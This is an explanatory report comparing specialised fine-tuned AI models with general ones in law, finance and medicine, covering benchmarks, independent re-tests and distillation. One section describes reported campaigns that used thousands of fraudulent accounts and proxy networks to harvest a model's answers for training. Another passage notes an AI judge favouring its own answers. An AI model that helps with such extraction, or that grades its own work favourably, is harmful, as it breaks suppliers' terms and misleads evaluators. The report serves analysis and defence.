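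Harvey first tried OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service and retrieval for case law research, and found both too weak for open-ended questions. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) announced in April that OpenAI had instead trained a custom model for Harvey on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of American case law. Lawyers at ten of the largest firms compared its answers with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. LawNext's *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (2024) reported a month later that Harvey was preparing to sell the model and adding other countries' law.

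Lawyers' 97% preference for Harvey's custom model over GPT-4 is striking but hard to interpret. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg says in OpenAI's *Harvey* that they usually chose the custom model's answer because it was longer and more complete. The piece gives no information on whether GPT-4 could search case law during the test. OpenAI and Harvey also both had a product to promote. In the same piece, Harvey's other founder, Gabe Pereyra, advised start-ups to choose problems hard enough that better models won't solve them "as a side effect".

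In May 2025, thirteen months after the announcement, Harvey added models from Anthropic and Google to its product. Harvey (2025) reported that seven general models, once it had adapted them to its software, beat the system it had originally tested on BigLaw Bench less than a year before. BigLaw Bench is Harvey's own set of legal tasks, which it scores against criteria written by lawyers.

General models improved quickly on that test. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports scores of about 60% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, and about 90% for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. One task concerns hearsay, roughly a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. US federal rules treat some such statements as not hearsay, and others as hearsay that a court may still admit. Early models mixed up the two groups or swapped them, but most models now sort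 them correctly. The rules are public, so any developer's training data will contain them, along with thousands of explanations.

Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* says that the new models forced Harvey to scrap its fine-tuned model, but Harvey's own posts don't mention retiring it. The general models clearly overtook Harvey's 2024 system, but nobody has published a test of whether they overtook the custom model at case-law research, which is what OpenAI trained it for. BigLaw Bench covers legal work in general, and in February 2026 Harvey still listed American case-law research as something general models handle badly even with search tools.

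### How fast a frozen lead disappears

| Specialised model | Announced | General model that passed it | Longest the lead can have lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | March 2023 | GPT-4, July 2023 | 4 months |
| Med-PaLM 2, against a carefully prompted rival | March 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt, November 2023 | 8 months |
| Med-PaLM 2, against plain questions | March 2023 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 18 months |
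| Harvey's first benchmarked system | 2024 | Seven models, May 2025 | Under a year |
| Harvey's case-law model | April 2024 | No published test | Unknown |

The specialised models stood still while general models, or the prompts that people gave them, got better. If a company never retrains, a rough estimate of how long it stays ahead is

months of lead = lead in points ÷ points the best rival gains per month on that task

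General models' scores on BigLaw Bench rose from about 60% to 89.2% in a year or so. *GPT-5 Tops Harvey's BigLaw Bench Eval* (Artificial Lawyer, 2025) reports the higher score, which GPT-5 reached in August 2025. At that rate, more than two points a month, general models would close a five-point lead in two or three months. Progress then slowed. In Harvey's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 91.0% in March 2026 (Harvey, 2026) and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% in July (Harvey, 2026). At the slower rate, about a third of a point a month, a five-point lead would last well over a year.

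The formula gives only a rough guess, because general models don't improve at a steady rate. On MedQA with plain questions, they gained 5.5 points in the 17 months to August 2024 and another 11.6 by September. A company that extrapolated from the slow period would have greatly underestimated the September gain.

Part of the recent slowdown on BigLaw Bench is also due to scores already being close to the maximum. Harvey's harder test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, counts a piece of work only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.5% on it in the same month that it scored 92.7% on BigLaw Bench. How long a specialised lead lasts in law therefore depends heavily on which kind of legal work a company sells.

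### Retraining on each new base

BloombergGPT was expensive to keep current. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on a rival open project, puts BloombergGPT's training at 650,000 GPU-hours, or $2.67 million, and warns that a financial model can quickly go out of date. Because Bloomberg had built everything from scratch, it could not simply move its work to a better base model. Thomson's final training run took 88,000 GPU-hours because it started from a base model that Alibaba had already paid for.

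Google's first Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on MedQA in December 2022. The next version, built on the new PaLM 2 base model, scored 86.5% three months later. Singhal and colleagues attribute the improvement to the better base model, the medical tuning and the prompting together. They give no score for PaLM 2 without the tuning, so the tuning's contribution is unknown.

Harvey resumed training models in 2026 and also changed base models quickly. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that Harvey's June model, built on GLM-5.1, met 91.3% of the criteria on the Legal Agent Benchmark, compared with 85.3% for the base model. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* says this put it ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Legaltech News' *Harvey Introduces Tenet, Its First Post-Trained AI Model for Legal* (2026) shows that Harvey had moved to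 Kimi K3 by 20 August. The June model's lead over the API models may well have been real, but Harvey still replaced its base within two months.

A company can retrain this way only if it has a base model to train on. In May 2026, OpenAI added a note to its 2024 announcement saying that it is winding down its fine-tuning platform. New customers can't use it, existing customers can start training jobs for only some months more, and models already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models. A company that fine-tunes a provider's hosted model therefore doesn't control how long it can use the result, whereas it can keep running downloaded weights indefinitely. This is a strong practical argument for starting from an open-weight model.

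### How far open-weight models trail

A company that starts from an open-weight model also starts behind the frontier, by about two months on the day of the latest release if Raschka's general index is a guide. The investment firm Activant Capital listed scores for 17 June 2026 on LegalBench, a set of 162 short legal tasks. Claude Fable 5 led with 88.6%, and DeepSeek V3, the best open-weight model listed, scored 80.8%.

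Activant describes the gap as shrinking, but scores from a single day can't show a trend. DeepSeek V3 also ranked above its successor, V4 Pro, which is a little odd. The grading may partly explain this. Harvey points out that LegalBench's standard grader looks for an exact match, so a model that writes "the mark is fanciful" fails a question whose expected answer is "fanciful". Some of the eight-point gap may come from how the models formatted their answers.

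Training time adds to the lag. Suppose a company downloads a new base model on its release day, when the model is two months behind the frontier, and takes three months to train it, as Thomson Reuters did. At launch, the base is about five months behind. If API models are gaining a third of a point a month on the company's task, tuning has to add just under two points to match them. If they are gaining two points a month, it has to add about ten. Thomson Reuters gained 5.1 points in law, which is enough in the slow case but far too little in the fast one.

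A shorter open-to-closed lag makes each round of catching up easier, but it does so for every competitor who downloads the same weights.

### Would one firm's judgement last longer?

Defenders of private data have a good reply to this history. The training material in all three fields (financial web pages, exam questions and court decisions) mostly covered knowledge that is also on the public web, so general models were bound to learn it eventually. But suppliers of general models can't scrape a particular firm's knowledge of how it makes decisions.

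In *How Harvey is reinventing legal work with AI*, an interview on the podcast Pioneers of AI, Pereyra says that general models already know some of a law firm's finished documents, because these often end up in public filings. He says the models lack the reasoning behind the documents, such as why a partner drafted a motion one way and not another, which is mostly in partners' heads and the firm's emails. Pereyra sells custom models to law firms, but he acknowledges that this material is hard to use. Much of the email belongs to clients, and a firm that works for two competitors can't let one client's material influence a model that serves the other.

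Some evidence supports the reply. In finance, the leads that survived GPT-4 were on tasks where people had drawn the boundaries between categories, and Hou and colleagues found in 2025 that specialised medical models were still 8 to 23 points ahead of GPT-5 on several tasks of that kind. Some of those specialised scores were already on record in 2023, so the lead has lasted more than two years without any retraining, much longer than any in the table above. But GPT-4o matched the specialised score on classifying drug interactions, so such leads are not permanent. Bridgewater's labels, the closest thing to firm-level judgement with published scores, have been tested against only two successive GPT releases.

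Unwritten judgement may be hard to describe, but a firm can often show it through examples, and Medprompt is a way of giving examples to a model rented through an API. If a few hundred past decisions in a prompt convey most of the partners' judgement, the firm still needs its private data but not a fine-tuned model. Judgement also shifts when partners retire or markets change, and a model trained on old decisions will keep repeating them.

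Harvey has tried something close to this with an invented law firm. Together with the start-up Engram, it trained a 27-billion-parameter model on about 100 million tokens of fictional client files, then tested it on finding useful precedents. The model finished tasks about as well as leading frontier models and cost 90% less per query, because it had learned from the files where to look and read far fewer documents. The experiment doesn't test Pereyra's claim about reasoning, because an invented firm has no partners whose judgement the model could learn.

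## Do claims for specialised models hold up when others test them?

Most of the favourable results for specialised models come from the companies that trained them, and those companies often wrote the tests too. Outsiders have repeated some of the comparisons, mainly in medicine and law. They have usually found smaller leads, and sometimes none.

### What a fair re-test needs

If a firm announces that its medical model scores 70% on an exam where a well-known chatbot scores 66%, the lead may come from a good base model rather than from the fine-tuning. A fair re-test therefore has to include the untuned base model. The firm may also have spent weeks on its own model's prompt and an afternoon on the chatbot's. Each model's prompt needs the same effort, and using one shared prompt doesn't solve this, because wording that suits one model often doesn't suit another. The questions should also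 be new to all the models, since any of them may have seen the exam in training.

The four points may also be chance. When two models answer the same n questions, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of those questions, the lead has a margin of error of roughly

margin = 2 × √(d / n)

If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, the margin of error on the medical test MedQA, which has 1,273 questions, is 2.5 points, so a four-point lead is probably real. On a 100-question test the margin is 9 points, and the same lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

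### Ten medical models against their own bases

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) applied all these controls to ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Other researchers had made each one by training an open-weight general model, such as Llama or Mistral, on medical material, mostly published papers and exam questions. The study compared each medical model with the exact model it came from.

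For each model and each set of questions, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples and kept the one that did best on practice questions. They left a model out of any test whose questions it had trained on, which removed three of the ten models from the medical-knowledge tests altogether. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled the test questions at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recomputed the medical model's lead each time. They counted a win only if the middle 95% of those leads lay above zero.

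| Questions | Examples in the prompt | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Each percentage is a share of all pairings of a model with a question set. The medical models lost more often than they won in every row, but many of their losses on medical knowledge came from not answering in the required format. When software forced every model to choose one of the listed answer letters, losses fell to 14.6% and about seven in ten comparisons were ties, so the medical training had mostly made no difference.

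Clinical Camel, a 70-billion-parameter model, lost its advantage over its base model, Llama 2, when both were shown example answers. Without examples in the prompt, it beat Llama 2 on seven of eight sets of questions about clinical notes. Only three of the sets had notes short enough to leave room for examples. On those, with three examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel won none and lost two. Its earlier gain probably came from answering in the expected form, since its training had included ordinary chat conversations, while that version of Llama 2 had not been trained to follow instructions. Med42-v1, built on the same Llama 2, kept its advantage, winning six of the eight sets without examples and two of the three with them.

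Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned both models in each pair on the practice questions for each test. The medical models kept an average lead of 1.6 points on medical knowledge but had no lead on clinical notes. A company that already has labelled examples of its task can therefore expect little extra benefit from continued pretraining on published text.

The result is weaker evidence about private text because, as Jeong and colleagues point out, the general models had probably been trained on much of the same published material. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) comes closer to the case of a company with its own archive, because the researchers trained their models on hospital notes. These smaller models matched or beat much larger ones trained only on general text. The larger models date from 2023 or before, so the size of that advantage is out of date, but some advantage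 may remain because notes full of one hospital's abbreviations are still rare on the web.

Developers seldom run these controls themselves. Jeong and colleagues checked the papers that introduced nine medical models. Six papers compared the new model with its base model, two partly accounted for the choice of prompt, and none tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

A re-test that leaves out a specialised model's base model can make the specialisation look more or less useful than it is. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. The paper warns against concluding that medical training doesn't work, since the general models were also newer and more extensively trained. The exception was MedGemma-27B, which often came second. Google, its developer, had already compared MedGemma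 with its base models, the general Gemma 3 models of the same size. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma lost only a little on general tests and scored well on medical ones for its size. It also reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma and the most expensive rival. The HIV ranking gives some outside support to Google's claim, which is more about efficiency than about beating frontier models.

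### When the baseline gets the same effort

Specialised models in fields other than language also need to be tested against well-prepared competitors. Researchers in genetics, satellite imaging and forecasting have built foundation models, which are trained on a huge amount of a field's data before being fine-tuned for a task. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared such models with simpler ones trained only on each task's labelled data, across more than fifty tasks.

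The genetics test has eighteen tasks, such as recognising stretches of DNA that regulate genes. The simple model used for comparison was a convolutional network, which slides a small window along the sequence. Xu and colleagues wrote software that used each task's training data to choose the width of the windows and the spacing between the positions read within them, and then to set the training options.

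| Model | DNA letters read before the task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide Transformer, 2.5 billion parameters, human genomes | 20.5 trillion | 0.656 |
| Standard convolutional network | 0 | 0.694 |
| Caduceus-PH, the best foundation model | 35 billion | 0.725 |
| Convolutional network after automatic tuning | 0 | 0.761 |

The best foundation model leads the standard network by about 3 points but trails the tuned one by nearly 4. In satellite imaging, the same procedure produced networks that matched the latest foundation models at classifying images.

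For forecasting, Xu and colleagues used autoregression, a method about a century old that predicts the next value in a series as a weighted sum of the last p values:

next value = w₁ × (last value) + w₂ × (the one before) + … + wₚ × (the p-th back)

An earlier study capped p at five and found that the method did badly. With p as high as 512, the method matched or beat every openly available forecasting model on the standard tests.

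Here, unequal effort may have favoured the simple network instead. Xu and colleagues took the foundation models' genetics scores from an earlier publication, assuming that each model's makers had already done their best for it, and put their own effort into the simple network. Large-scale pretraining has also worked far better for text than for DNA. But the finding about labelled data agrees with the patent tests at Clarivate.

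### Two opposite verdicts on doctors' questions

The most heated dispute over finished products is also in medicine. OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions from the medical literature, and the company estimates that about 40% of physicians use it. UpToDate Expert AI does similar work for UpToDate, a long-established medical reference. In December 2025, researchers at the hospital system NYU Langone posted *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which found that both tools scored lower than GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 questions.

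*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' reports with the final paper, in a *Peer Review File* (2026). One reviewer objected that half of the comparison was circular, because OpenAI had written HealthBench, one of the two question sets, and an OpenAI model had graded the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 came top. Both question sets were public, so the newest models might have trained on them. The team had also typed questions into the clinical tools by hand but sent them to the general models through APIs. Another reviewer suggested that such tests partly measure how much newer a model is than the test, which helps suppliers that release models often.

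In response, the team collected 100 questions that clinicians had put to the hospital's own version of GPT during routine care. Twelve doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them, and each answer received three ratings. Gemini scored 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, scored 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. Each doctor preferred the general models on average. The general models therefore kept their lead on unseen questions with human graders. But the questions came from people who had chosen to ask GPT, and the doctors found no significant difference in harmful or invented content.

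Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study. It accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its API to build a competing product and it had refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests under the journal's rules.

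Within weeks, a larger study reached the opposite verdict. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. They showed pairs of anonymous answers to 149 physicians, each of whom judged questions in their own specialty. The score is the win difference:

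win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

OpenEvidence scored +24.7% on accuracy, compared with −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. Its lead was larger on source quality, where it scored +38.8%.

That study also has weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors, although the researchers don't work for the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and about 1.2% completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among doctors without an OpenEvidence account. Length also mattered, since every system had a positive accuracy score when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. Feng and colleagues gave the frontier models little prompting but let them search the web.

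| | Vishwanath and colleagues' added test | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Clinicians using a hospital's GPT | Doctors using OpenEvidence |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Judges | 12 doctors | 149 doctors, matched by specialty |
| Method | Rate each answer alone | Choose between two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Web page | API |
| Winner | General models | OpenEvidence |

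In each study, doctors had originally put the questions to the same kind of system that won. That may be the main reason the studies disagree, because doctors plausibly bring different problems to a reference tool and to a chatbot. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model.

The source of the questions can't fully explain the different results. When Feng and colleagues repeated their test on questions from OpenAI's HealthBench, OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell but stayed positive, at +14.1%. Vishwanath and colleagues had used questions from the same set, with AI models checking answers against a list of criteria, and the general models won. So the method of judging matters as well. AI judges are a doubtful substitute for doctors here. When GPT-5.5 acted as a judge in Feng and colleagues'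 test, it strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings of the four systems correlated negatively with the doctors'.

In November 2026, a Chinese team with no obvious stake in either side added a third result. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested eight general models and two medical ones, OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4, on 1,536 items that physicians had written in Chinese. All ten answered at least 311 of 319 guideline questions correctly, so recall of guidelines no longer separates the models. On the harder items, models scored between 0 and 1 for meeting physicians' criteria. When the item stated the clinical question, Baichuan-M4 came first with 0.658 and OpenEvidence seventh with 0.363. When the model had to find the problem itself from a laboratory report, OpenEvidence came first with 0.447,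 Baichuan-M4 second with 0.374 and the general model Kimi K3 third with 0.345.

Overall the two medical systems ranked first and second, but OpenEvidence was only 0.003 ahead of Kimi K3. Some points required naming a source, usually a Chinese guideline, though the prompts did not request one. That probably hurt OpenEvidence and may have helped a Chinese medical model. Zhao and colleagues say two medical systems are too few to judge the whole class.

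The case for specialised medical products is thus stronger than the December 2025 headline suggested, though it depends on the kind of question. But the three studies can't show that training on medical data produced the result, because OpenEvidence has its own search and layout, and no study tested its underlying model without them.

### Legal research

The company Vals AI has run the best-known outside tests of legal products. Its first report, in February 2025, tested products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters and others on document work such as summarising and extracting information. Customers then asked for a comparison with general chatbots, and that October Vals AI published *VLAIR* (2025), which compared ChatGPT with three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage.

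The design meets two of the conditions for a fair test. Law firms wrote the 200 questions and the reference answers, and no supplier saw them beforehand. Lawyers and law librarians graded anonymous responses, with at least two graders for each. All the systems received the bare question and nobody tuned a prompt for any of them, so the test treated them equally without matching the effort put into each. Some of the participants are also customers of Vals AI.

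The legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They were 6 points ahead on whether the answer cited valid and relevant sources, which counted for 40% of the total and so added about 2.4 points to their overall lead. All four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The AI products' scores are too close to rank them with much confidence, because a score near 80% on 200 questions can easily vary by five points.

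ChatGPT did best on questions that required the latest guidance because it could search the open web, while legal products often search only their own databases. Vals AI credits those databases for the legal products' better citations, though most of the documents in them are public. The products' advantage in citations came from what they could look up, as in Thomson Reuters' own tests of factuality. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025 and warned that the gap might close as general models gained better research tools.

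The largest suppliers are missing from the Vals AI report. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI lets every supplier withdraw after the test. Suppliers probably would not take part otherwise, but poor results may never be published. The published average for legal products could therefore be too high, and the report provides little evidence about products from the companies with the largest private archives.

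### Claims that only the company can check

The best-known company claims of 2026 have had much less outside testing than OpenEvidence has. An outsider would need Bridgewater's documents and its investors' labels to repeat the fund's document-sorting test. C3 AI's 13-point lead depends on a programming framework that is private by design. Other companies can run Harvey's legal benchmark, as Thomson Reuters has, but Harvey's Tenet model runs inside its own product, so Harvey's scores are the main evidence for what the model's training added.

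Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson* cites two outside reviews of Thomson. A law professor at Washington University compared it with ChatGPT and Claude on questions from his corporate tax course and preferred Thomson overall, particularly for its linked citations to treatises. A group from Queen's University and Cornell found that its citations held up against those of frontier models, even on Canadian employment law. The company gives no scores, and both reviews praise citations, which depend heavily on search. Anyone with the hardware could test the gain from tuning more directly by downloading Thomson-1.0-Small and its base model and comparing them on questions that Thomson Reuters didn't write.

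Few companies will go even that far, because releasing what outsiders need to test a model can destroy its advantage. Bridgewater's private labels are valuable as long as general models have not learned from them. If the fund published its test documents with the investors' answers, developers could train the next generation of models on them, and a rival fund could study how the investors judge the documents. The test would also become unreliable, since high scores might only reflect memorised answers.

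Hospitals also face legal and ethical obstacles to letting others test their models. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* warns that models trained on patients' notes can leak private details, so nobody should release them publicly without first checking for leaks. A hospital may therefore have to withhold both the data and the weights.

Testers face the same problem, as the dispute over OpenEvidence shows. The NYU team published its grading rubric and some sample questions but not the full set of 100. UpToDate called the sample non-reproducible, and Feng and colleagues say they couldn't work out exactly why their results differed. They released their own 620 questions, after using an AI model to reword them and remove identifying details. Anyone can now check that result, but developers can also train on the questions, which will make them less useful for testing future models.

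Limited access to the products also constrains independent testing. In the *Peer Review File*, the NYU team explains that it used the clinical tools' web pages because they offered no API. OpenEvidence says it had declined to give the team API access. Feng and colleagues did get API access, and OpenEvidence helped design their survey and ran it. A supplier that decides who can test its product properly has some influence over the results that reach the public.

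A neutral tester can keep the questions confidential, as Vals AI does, but can test only suppliers willing to take part. A company can also run the controls itself and publish the scores without the documents. Bridgewater could use documents newer than any in the training data to run the comparisons its write-up leaves out, such as one with a rented model that has the investors' labels in its prompt. If it also reported the number of test documents, readers could work out the margin of error, though they would still have to trust the fund's scores.

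## Can a competitor copy a fine-tuned model?

A company can lose its lead to a copy even if it keeps its labels, documents and model weights private. If a competitor can use the product, it can send it questions and train another model on the answers. Otherwise, the competitor can repeat the method by making its own training data and fine-tuning the same open-weight model.

### Training on another model's answers

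To imitate a model, a competitor collects questions, records the model's answers and uses the pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't require the model's weights. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the training loss, which is the usual supervised loss with the target model's answers in place of an expert's. On-policy distillation is usually not possible because it needs token probabilities, which most suppliers of closed models don't disclose.

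In 2023 several teams fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers then compared pairs of anonymous answers to 255 prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

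On tests with fixed answers, by contrast, the imitation models scored no higher than the untuned ones, and sometimes lower, however much imitation data they had. These tests covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. For example, when asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on an older one, both ChatGPT and an imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the imitation model's was completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject would probably miss the difference. Scores did rise steadily with the size of the base model.

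Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Starting from ten factual questions about Wikipedia subjects, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones with answers. A model tuned on these improved greatly on such questions and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy, whereas tuning on 100,000 general ChatGPT outputs had brought no improvement on them. People often cite the study as proof that imitation fails, but that conclusion applies to cloning a general assistant in 2023. A fine-tuned model that sorts patents or reads central-bank papers is much easier to copy, because a few thousand questions can cover most of what it does.

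With a stronger base model, even a tiny set of examples can teach a general skill. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, each with step-by-step reasoning written by a Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours, which costs well under $50. They also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. It solved 17 of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, up from 8 before fine-tuning. OpenAI's o1-preview, released a few months earlier, averaged about 13.

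The $50 doesn't include the work of choosing the 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000, or the cost of the base model, which Alibaba had already paid for. The copy was also uneven. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 49.0% to 59.6%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%. The examples seem to have taught the model to reason longer with mathematics it already knew, but they could not teach it science it had never learned.

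*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) separates skills from knowledge more cleanly. The researchers trained two teachers from the same starting model, one on extra facts and the other on combining known facts in branching patterns that the student had never practised. With Qwen3-4B as the starting model, the first teacher scored 100% on the new facts and 0.6% on the branching problems, while the second scored 0% and 100%. On-policy distillation passed on the skill but not the facts, probably because the student learns from text it writes itself and rarely writes a fact it has never seen. A competitor who trains on a model's recorded answers can also copy facts, but only those its questions happen to bring out.

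*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a copy that scores as well as the original may still be worse at something the test leaves out. The seller of the original can use this argument with careful buyers, but it is weaker for a narrow product, which has few other abilities that customers would miss.

### Distillation campaigns in 2026

AI labs now appear to imitate each other on a far larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is nearly 200 times as many conversations as Gudibande and colleagues collected. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek also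 had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so Claude served as the grader for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's next account, *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), covers activity up to August and names seven China-based labs. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported that operators linked to Alibaba ran the largest campaign, which involved 151 million queries according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

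Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the base model of Harvey's Tenet. They also name Alibaba, whose Qwen models Thomson Reuters built on, and Z.AI, whose GLM models Harvey used in June. China's commerce ministry replied that such accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

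Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because it sells Claude and supports the export controls they help to justify. It describes its evidence, such as request metadata that matched the public profiles of Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check it. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much the accused labs gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. It is therefore unknown how well Kimi K3 would score without Claude's answers.

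Successful imitation on this scale would not contradict the 2023 study, because Gudibande and colleagues said broad imitation might work with an enormous amount of data or a better base model, and these labs have both. If the accusations are right, distillation is one reason open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have contracts that bar customers from using outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic and the US agencies say that the distillation campaigns broke suppliers' terms. These terms restrain identifiable customers much better than anonymous ones who buy through resellers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, yet it found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It now relies on software that detects repetitive requests and on stricter identity checks. The agencies also advise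 suppliers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful to the copier.

A company that sells a specialised model should find copying easier to police. Harvey and Thomson Reuters know which firms their customers are, and a firm that sent 10,000 near-identical questions about indemnities would stand out. But clauses that bar customers from training a competitor on a model's answers also limit the company itself. If it trains its own model on a frontier model's answers, it needs to know whether the supplier would consider that model a competitor.

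### Harvey opens its benchmark

Harvey made the second route easy to study. In May 2026 it released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which can serve as training material as well as a test. At launch it had more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 grading criteria, according to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). Each task gives a model a short request of the kind a partner would write and a folder of client documents, and the model has to produce a finished memo or contract. Harvey first published only part of the data, but Mercor's *Harvey LAB* now lists the full task set, the rubrics and the harness (the software that gives a model tools, instructions and checks) as available under the MIT licence. Harvey's competitors may therefore use all of it commercially.

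Teams report two scores on LAB. The mean score is the share of criteria that a model meets, averaged over the tasks. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion. A task has about 60 criteria, so if a model met each one with probability p, independently of the others, then

all-pass rate = p⁶⁰

At p = 0.91 this comes to about 0.3%. In tests by Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains open-weight models, Claude Opus 4.7 had a mean score of 0.911 and fully passed 14 of 100 tasks. That is far more than 0.3%, so its failures must be concentrated in the harder tasks. Even so, raising the mean score by a few points can double the all-pass rate.

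In the three and a half months after the launch, Harvey and its partners improved several open-weight models on the benchmark.

| Starting model | Partner | Change | Fully passed before | Fully passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Fireworks AI | Supervised fine-tuning | 11 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| GLM-5.1 | Applied Compute | Reinforcement learning on all weights | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Kimi K3 (becomes Tenet) | Fireworks AI | Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 10.8% | 19.7% |
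| GLM-5.1 | Fireworks AI | No training, but may consult Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because the teams used different graders, harnesses and test tasks. Untuned GLM-5.1 passed 12% of tasks in Fireworks's test and 5.9% in Applied Compute's, a difference about as large as most of the gains.

### What the training taught

Fireworks fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 with a simple method that needed no labeling by lawyers. It ran the model on LAB tasks, kept the attempts that satisfied the rubrics and trained the model on those. The mean score rose from 0.863 to 0.876, and the model completed four more of the 100 test tasks. That gain of four tasks could easily be chance, since the margin of error would be about 6 points even if the two versions had differed on only ten tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the mean score to 0.886, but that figure may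 be slightly too high because Fireworks measured progress on the test tasks throughout the run.

Applied Compute's result with GLM-5.1 is firmer. Training raised the number of test tasks that the model fully passed from about 11 to about 23 out of 180. The model met 243 more criteria by giving exact figures instead of rounding 1.9 to 2, another 185 by reliably producing the requested document, and 70 by no longer inventing things that were not in the client's files. It also read fewer files in bulk. A competitor that downloaded GLM-5.1 would find the same faults and could train them away with the same public rubrics. The maker of GLM could also fix them in its next release.

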